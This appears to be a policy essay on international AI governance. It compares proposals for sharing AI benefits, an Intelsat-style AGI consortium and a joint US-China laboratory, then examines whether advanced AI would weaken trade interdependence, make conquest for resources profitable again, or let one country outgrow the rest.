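A country too poor to buy shares might receive benefits without paying for them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists three things that companies and governments could share: the resources used to build AI, such as chips and training data; access to finished models; and money. Some supporters mainly want to help poorer countries grow, or to make them less dependent on foreign technology. Others see sharing as a way for a leading country to win allies and persuade them to accept safety standards.

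The report discusses a bargain like Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Countries would get access to AI's benefits if they agreed to develop it safely and not to spread the riskiest models. However, recipients can misuse technology shared in this way. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

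Either companies or governments would have to fund these proposals. Under one called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of world output. A company might agree while such profits seem remote, but it would have more reason to back out as they became more likely. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap in October 2025 and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company instead.

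Anthropic has put about 5 per cent of its shares, worth around $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund, and each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holding. No foreign government has a right to any of this money.

Governments also have a poor record of sharing wealth with other countries. Only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN target for foreign aid, 0.7 per cent of national income, in 2023. Even if a country met the target, that share of its income, spread across the rest of the world, would do little to compensate a great power that had lost a race to AGI.

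Dennis and colleagues think that benefit sharing could discourage racing by leaving the losers better off. A country with little chance of winning might prefer a reliable share of the benefits to an expensive and risky project of its own. This could work for a middle-sized country considering whether to enter the race. The United States and China are already in it, and Dennis and colleagues expect any programme aimed at a competitor to face greater political and security obstacles. As of January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were not even available in China.

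How sharing affects a race to build advanced AI depends on what the leading country shares. Sharing money reveals no secrets, although the recipient may spend it on chips. Sharing technology that helps a trailing country catch up could intensify the race, because a country that had no hope of winning might join once it had a chance.

A company can watch for misuse of a model it rents out, but it cannot recall model files it has released. Renting is therefore the safer way to share AI, but it also gives the supplier more leverage. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could let others come to rely on its models and then threaten to withdraw them, or could impose new trade controls and present their removal as a benefit. A government that expected such treatment might try to build its own models instead.

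### A consortium modelled on Intelsat

Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964, built the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) cites Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology with great commercial and strategic value. The members, at first the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries, contributed capital and paid to use the satellites. In return they received a share of the revenue and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. An American company managed the system and hired others to build it.

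Intelsat allocated votes by expected use, which initially gave the United States 60.1 per cent. Important decisions also needed the support of members holding another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. If talks on budgets, contracts or launches remained stuck for 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay the Americans on those matters but not block them permanently. Members had agreed to renegotiate these terms, and from 1973 they capped the American vote at 40 per cent.

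Intelsat reached every inhabited continent within five years, but it did not bring the Cold War rivals together. The United States wanted a network that would win over developing countries before the Soviet Union could, and the Soviet Union set up a competing system called Intersputnik. The armed forces on both sides built their own satellites. Intelsat is therefore a precedent for sharing a technology with allies to compete better with a rival.

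The United States also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory to run a worldwide satellite network. An AI company can serve foreign customers without ground stations. But MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States relies on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, and the Dutch machines and Korean memory in the chip supply chain would give those allies some bargaining power.

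Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a detailed but tentative plan based on this history. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban training frontier models outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The United States would provide and own 52 per cent of the equity, the other founders would share 15 per cent, countries in good standing would receive 10 per cent without paying, and the rest would be for sale.

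The main danger for the other founders is that the United States might take over the project once it succeeded. Half of the data centres would be in other member countries, and every founder could shut all of them down with a kill switch. The project would also encrypt and divide its models so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures would also make the models harder to steal, although a project with staff and sites in nine countries would have to monitor more people than a single company does.

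The voting rules would restrain the United States but give China hardly any influence. Releasing a model or deciding what goals to train into it would require two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block either decision. But the founders would together hold 67 per cent of the equity, just over two-thirds, so China could not block a decision they all supported even if it bought all the equity on sale.

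To be in good standing, China would also have to stop training frontier models. In return, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, permission to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and some equity. Half of the equity for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them and half according to population. If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9 per cent of the project. If China refused, members would cut it off from all AI-related trade.

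These terms would leave China dependent on a technology that its rival controlled, so it would probably refuse them unless it had already fallen far behind. Forethought wants the project to do training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it can slow down at the dangerous moments. Until the project had a secure lead, China would see a rival alliance speeding up. On Copeland's theory, China would have the most reason to act before the alliance could carry out its threat to cut China off.

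### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American AI company with a leading Chinese one, for instance OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment into the new laboratory, which would develop one model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Both countries would get powerful AI at the same time, so neither would gain a decisive military advantage from it.

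Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory through which two countries would share AI models. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so one country can give a model away and still have it. They want a joint laboratory rather than a promise to share models because either government might otherwise keep its best model secret.

A country could still cheat by taking a copy of the shared model and secretly using a little more compute to improve it, which would put it ahead of its partner. To make this harder, the joint laboratory would have to use most of the two countries' compute, and inspectors would have to monitor the rest. Staff from each country would learn a good deal about what the other could do, but verification would still be necessary.

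Chips are also harder to share than software, because two countries cannot use the same chip at once. Goldstein and Salib want a roughly equal split of the computing power that runs the finished models, since a country with 10,000 times as much could run 10,000 times as many copies. Under the looser of Rhodium Group's two policy scenarios, the United States would have seven times as much AI compute as China in 2027. If that ratio held for running models, an equal split would require the United States to give China three of every seven units it had, leaving each country with four, while current US export controls are meant to keep that computing power from China.

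The plan is for ideas to pass between the two countries, which Goldstein and Salib regard as an advantage because the aim is for both to advance together. But a model that was dangerous in either government's hands would then be in both, and thieves could steal it from either country. Bostrom doubts that an international laboratory could keep its secrets while employing people from all over the world. He also warns that such a laboratory would not stop other projects unless its members agreed to ban them.

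### How the four proposals compare

The table applies three tests to each proposal, assuming that China loses the race. The judgements are based on the proposals' terms and the weaknesses described above.

| Proposal | Would the loser gain enough? | Would it believe the promise? | Would sharing spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Perhaps on profit, if it could buy about a fifth of the winner; not on military power | In ordinary times, but a freeze is likely in a crisis | Very little |
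| Benefit sharing | Unlikely for a great power, more likely for a smaller country | Only weakly, since donors can stop giving | Not through money; most through models that anyone can download |
| Intelsat-style consortium | No, unless it were already far behind | More for the founders than for outsiders | Some, mainly among the founders |
| Joint laboratory | Yes, because it would have the same AI | Only with inspection of work outside the laboratory | A great deal, to the rival itself |

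Of the four proposals, only the joint laboratory directly addresses the fear of coming second in military power. It is also the only one that gives each side about half of the prize. In the hypothetical example, a state with a share that size had no reason to join a race even if its rival had already started one. Open global investment is much easier to adopt and reveals far less, but it offers income to governments that may worry more about their safety.

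These promises would all be hard to enforce if AI let one country outgrow all the others, because that country would have little to fear from breaking its word. Arrangements that transfer something beforehand, such as data centres on foreign soil or a copy of the model, are therefore more believable than a promise of future dividends, but they also increase the risk of theft or misuse the most.

An equal split would be easiest to agree on while neither side knew who would win. Suppose the winner gets a prize worth 100. A country with an even chance of winning expects 50, so it gives up nothing on average by agreeing to share equally. A country with an 80 per cent chance expects 80, so it would give up 30 on average. Even if it thought a joint project carried no risk of a catastrophe that destroyed the prize, it would accept only if it thought racing carried at least a 37.5 per cent risk of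 one. The United States is ahead, so it would offer China half only if it strongly feared AI or seriously doubted its lead.

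## How advanced AI could change countries' need for each other

Economic ties restrain a government only while it needs other countries as suppliers or customers. If AI and robots could do most kinds of work, that need might shrink just as the rivalry over AI became most dangerous. Some writers expect countries to become nearly self-sufficient, or one country's economy to outgrow all the others. Economists at the WTO, however, expect AI to increase trade.

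### Why automation could shrink the gains from trade

Countries trade partly because labour is cheaper in some places than in others. Suppose the labour for a shirt costs $2 abroad and $9 at home, and shipping and tariffs add $3 to an imported one. Importing the shirt saves $4. If a robot could do the work for $1.50 in either country, importing the shirt would cost $3 more than making it at home. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a 2021 warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI may reverse development strategies based on cheap labour. Countries also import goods that their own workers do not know how to make, but they would have less need to if an AI could give any factory the knowledge of a foreign engineer.

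Robots would still need metals, land, energy and chips. Mineral deposits are unevenly spread, so trade in minerals would continue, and mineral prices might rise as automated factories used more of them. Energy trade is less certain to last. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes a scenario of self-sufficient states in which cheaper solar power reduces energy imports and governments give up some efficient trade because they want to be independent.

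Automation would probably first reduce trade between the United States and China in clothes, toys and appliances, the kind of trade that may do most to discourage a war. Rare earths and chips, which both governments already use as leverage, would make up a larger share of the remaining trade.

### Would resources become worth conquering?

Most of a rich country's income comes from its people's work, which an invader has trouble capturing because workers can flee, resist or do their jobs badly. Suppose that of every 100 units of income, work produces 60, machines 35 and natural resources 5. If war destroys the machines and the population refuses to cooperate, the invader gains 5. If automation raised the share from natural resources to 40, the invader could gain 40 by using its own robots to do the mining. It would also lose less by attacking, because it would no longer need the other country's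 workers.

Some research on territorial ambition fits this argument. *Producing Goods and Projecting Power* (Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon, 2019) argues that the less a state relies on income from land, the less it seeks to control territory and the more it seeks access to distant markets. *Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar idea to explain why conquest for profit has declined and why some states still have strong economic motives for it. If automation made land a larger source of income again, interest in conquest might return. But an automated economy might earn most of its income from data centres and robots, and a country can build more of those without taking territory. Conquest would then become more attractive only if land or minerals limited growth.

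The argument also depends on an invader being able to seize and use resources easily. In *The Oil Wars Myth*, the political scientist Emily Meierding disputes this for oil. She finds that countries do not start major wars to acquire it, because the difficulties deter even the most powerful. An article in Good Authority lists four: fighting damages the oilfields, local people sabotage the occupier's operations, other countries punish the invader, and investors stay away. Lawfare gives the example of Iraq, which faced sanctions and military force after it seized Kuwait in 1990, and adds that conquest deters the foreign companies that many countries need to run their oilfields.

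Countries fought for gold, spices, salt and iron between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the conclusion to Meierding's book, explains that by 1912, when oil had become valuable enough to fight over, nationalism had made local people more likely to resist foreign rule. The obstacles to conquest depend on historical conditions, which AI could change again. Robots could run a mine without local workers or foreign companies, drones could guard it, and a self-sufficient invader would have less to fear from sanctions. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum post, suggests that AGI could also make fighting cheaper because copying a program costs almost nothing.

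Other obstacles to conquest would remain. Nuclear weapons would still protect the countries that have them, and a rich country could usually buy copper for less than the cost of a war. Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies after it could no longer buy their oil, so conquest may depend on access to markets as well as on the value of the resource. AI might also make resources less scarce, and Rendall and colleagues note that very fast growth could largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. Chip factories would probably remain harder for an invader to use than mines, because they depend on the cross-border supply chains that Brooks describes.

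### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could gain an overwhelming advantage through economic growth alone. He leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it.

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. AGI and robots could change this by letting a country turn its output into more labour. The extra labour would produce more output, which would pay for still more labour, so growth would keep speeding up. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones.

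Accelerating growth can turn a modest lead into a huge one. Suppose two countries neither trade nor share technology, and one has an economy 50 per cent larger than the other's. At 3 per cent growth, the smaller country is about 14 years behind. If both follow the same growth path, 14 years apart, until each doubles its output every two years, the gap will equal seven doublings, and the larger economy will be 128 times the size of the smaller one.

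Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the bloc matters more than the individual country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc must therefore produce more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trading with them. With that share, it could also threaten to stop trading unless the others accepted terms that preserved its lead.

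Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 per cent. The American economy is about a third as large as all the others combined. If it grew eightfold relative to them, the United States would produce about 73 per cent of world output. By the same calculation, China would produce two-thirds. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

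Britain's rise shows that new technology can greatly increase a country's share of the world economy, but it took four centuries and left Britain with far less than half. Britain also relied on imported cotton and foreign customers, and Germany and the United States industrialised partly by copying British methods. Its history therefore gives little support to the idea that a country leading in AI could cut others off and keep growing faster than them.

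Ending trade would be expensive at first because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that output falls to a third everywhere. A leading country that had produced more than half of world output would still produce more than half. Recovery would take about 1.6 doublings of output, which is 19 months if output doubled every year and 11 days if it doubled every week. A government might accept that loss in return for lasting dominance, although Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more plausible than a sudden one.

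The losses might not be equal, however. If the leader lost access to the machines that make chips, its growth might not resume until it learned to build them. The leader would be safer waiting until it could replace its most important imports, which would give other countries time to respond.

### Could other countries copy the leader?

Davidson considers technological diffusion the strongest objection to his argument. The leading country has to discover each new technology, while other countries can copy it, as Japan and China did during their periods of rapid growth. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Foreign companies can also train their own models on the outputs of models they rent, or reverse-engineer robots they buy.

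The leading country's own companies would help its technology spread. American AI could design a better robot, but most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. American companies would have good reason to sell their AI to a German manufacturer, which would build the robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales, making the country poorer at first in order to increase its share of the world economy.

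Copying might still be too slow for other countries to keep up. Suppose that technology in the leading country advanced 100 times as fast as it does today, while foreign engineers took six months to copy a product. They would be behind by 50 years of progress at today's pace. If their own AI let them copy ten times as fast, they would be only five years behind. Whether other countries can keep up therefore depends on whether they also have strong AI, and on whether the leader lets them use its models for copying.

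Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. The allies would have some reason to hesitate, since a majority within the bloc could later exclude the others in the same way, but he thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the bloc together.

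A country that saw a rival outgrowing it might go to war before it fell further behind. Rendall and colleagues point out that scholars of international relations since Thucydides have treated uneven growth as a cause of war. Trade would make such a shift in power less likely by spreading technology, but this would give a leading country that cared mainly about relative gains a reason to restrict trade.

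Davidson acknowledges that most economists doubt AGI would speed up growth by much. AI researchers are more open to the idea. In the 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the researchers saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which would slow the growth that Davidson's argument depends on.

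### Why the WTO expects more trade

The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* projects that AI will make world trade 34 to 37 per cent larger in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and world GDP 12 to 13 per cent larger. Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, call the trade increase the "40 by 40" effect. About half of it comes from lower trade costs, as AI translates documents, plans shipments and helps companies follow customs rules. The rest comes from demand for AI services, which a few regions sell to the world, and from larger productivity gains in industries that already trade a lot.

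There is some evidence that AI can lower trade costs. The WTO cites a study of eBay, where automatic translation increased the quantity of American exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America by 17.5 per cent, equivalent to cutting the distance between the countries by more than a third. The study covers only the language barrier, on one marketplace with mostly small sellers, so it doesn't show what would happen if robots made most goods.

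The projection assumes much slower change than Davidson does. It takes its average productivity gain from a 2024 estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that AI will add 0.68 percentage points to yearly productivity growth. They say this may be too low because it leaves out AI's potential to speed up the discovery of new ideas. In the WTO model, AI services make up only about 2 per cent of world output in 2040. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the projections, says that AI's effect on how income is divided depends on its long-run growth and on how well labour and machines complement each other.

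More trade would not necessarily make countries need each other more. On the WTO's figures, trade would be about a fifth larger relative to output with AI than without it. Suppose a country would spend 20 per cent of its income on imports without AI and 24 per cent with it. By the standard formula for the gains from trade, losing all imports would cost the country 4.4 per cent of its income without AI, if *ε*, which measures how easily buyers can switch suppliers, is 5. If AI also made foreign goods easier to replace, so that *ε* rose to 10, the loss would be only 2.7 per cent, and a government would have less to lose by breaking off trade even though trade had grown.

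The WTO forecast therefore doesn't support the hope that trade will restrain governments unless foreign suppliers remain hard to replace. Industrial specialisation gives some reason to expect that they will. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) shows, with trade data on more than 800 products, that countries tend to export goods related to those they already make well. A country that is good at making cars, for example, is more likely to be good at making electronics too. Groups of suppliers and skilled workers build up knowledge of how to make things, and much of it is never written down for an AI to read. A very capable AI with its own laboratories and robots might rediscover this knowledge, but it would need to run physical experiments and build new equipment.

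### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries will not build the most advanced AI themselves, but the WTO projections suggest that they could still benefit a lot. If poorer countries do not catch up in digital infrastructure, AI would raise income by 8 per cent in low-income countries and 14 per cent in high-income ones. If they close half the infrastructure gap and become better at using AI, low-income countries would gain 15 per cent and high-income ones about 12 per cent.

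In *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), Schellekens, the UN Development Programme's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, thinks AI could help some countries skip stages of development but expects it mainly to widen the gaps between countries. Fewer than one in five rural residents of the region can use basic spreadsheet functions. Rich countries can pay to retrain displaced workers, while Vietnam and the Philippines may lose jobs without having the money to help the workers affected. Governments that cannot inspect foreign AI systems could come to depend on them for years.

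In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht considers a harsher outcome in which countries without a frontier developer become richer but lose influence. He assumes that AI keeps improving rapidly and that its American makers capture most of the gains. Those companies and their government would have several reasons to restrict access to the best models, including scarce computing power, the risk of misuse, and foreign companies training on the models' answers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only American organisations early access to its Mythos model, which had given them a two-month head start by late May. The US government later used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, effectively cutting off worldwide access to another model, Claude Fable 5.

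A two-month delay would matter little to a hospital that used AI to write letters, but it could matter much more in cyberwarfare or financial trading, where a model has to be better than an opponent's. Leicht therefore thinks countries should secure access to American AI instead of trying to build weaker versions themselves. Protecting a domestic AI company would leave other industries with worse tools, and they might then need protection too. South Korea and Taiwan once protected their industries and later competed successfully abroad, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time.

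Countries would need something to offer in return for access to advanced AI. Leicht suggests they provide sites and electricity for American data centres, which the United States would be reluctant to lose after paying for them. Other countries could rely on goods that AI companies cannot easily replace, such as Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory chips. German and Japanese manufacturing skill might remain valuable because even a very capable AI would need factories to make what it designs.

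The United States and the countries that use its AI would depend on each other, but often unequally. Suppose a country hosted 3 per cent of an American company's computing power and used the company's models in most of its hospitals, banks and ministries. If relations broke down, the company would lose a small part of its business, while the country might struggle to run basic services. A country that supplied essential chipmaking machines would have much more leverage, at least until AI helped the United States to replace it as a supplier. Countries that sell mainly labour, including call-centre work, would have the least leverage, because AI would replace that labour while they came to depend on AI.

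Leicht accepts that his strategy requires lasting technological dependence. The strategy may make sense for a middle-sized country, but it would do little to restrain the United States. Countries with strong bargaining positions could in theory demand safety tests in return for machines or electricity. They would have to act together, because the United States could otherwise turn to a less demanding supplier. A country worried about losing access to AI might also ask for better access instead of safety tests.

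### How long the ties might last

Each forecast depends on an assumption that new evidence could weaken.

| Forecast | Main assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Countries become self-sufficient | AI and robots replace foreign skill as well as foreign labour | Automated factories that still need foreign parts and specialists |
| Conquest becomes profitable | Land or minerals limit growth, and an invader can put them to use | Cheap substitutes, or occupied mines that cost more than they yield |
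| One country outgrows the rest | Growth speeds up with size, and the leader can prevent copying | Steady growth after AGI, or followers that stay close behind |
| AI increases trade by over a third | AI raises productivity gradually and countries remain specialised | Production moving home faster than trade costs fall |
| Most countries lose influence | The best models stay well ahead and their makers restrict access | Open models that can do nearly all valuable work |

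For at least the next few years, AI will probably increase countries' need for one another's hardware. The WTO projects that by 2040 AI will raise world demand for electronic equipment by up to 40 per cent and for electricity by up to 21 per cent. A country that developed AGI soon would still need foreign machines, memory and chips to run it on a large scale. AI that can do office work may also arrive well before robots that can build a chip factory, so these ties could continue after AGI arrives.

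Economic ties between countries would weaken once a country could build its own mines, power stations and chip factories without foreign help. If governments made their most dangerous decisions about AI before then, the threat of losing supplies could still influence those decisions. If a slower race continued until countries were nearly self-sufficient, that threat would have little effect. A slowdown in AI development could therefore outlast the economic ties that helped cause it, unless it also slowed the automation of industry.

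Governments may also act on expected changes before they happen. China already has some reason to use its mineral leverage before the United States finds other suppliers, and the United States has some reason to delay any lasting concession until then. An agreement reached in the meantime would therefore need to be enforced by something other than the threat to stop trade. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms agreements and might let countries make binding commitments. Those tools would help here only if they worked, and rival governments trusted them, before the supply ties weakened.
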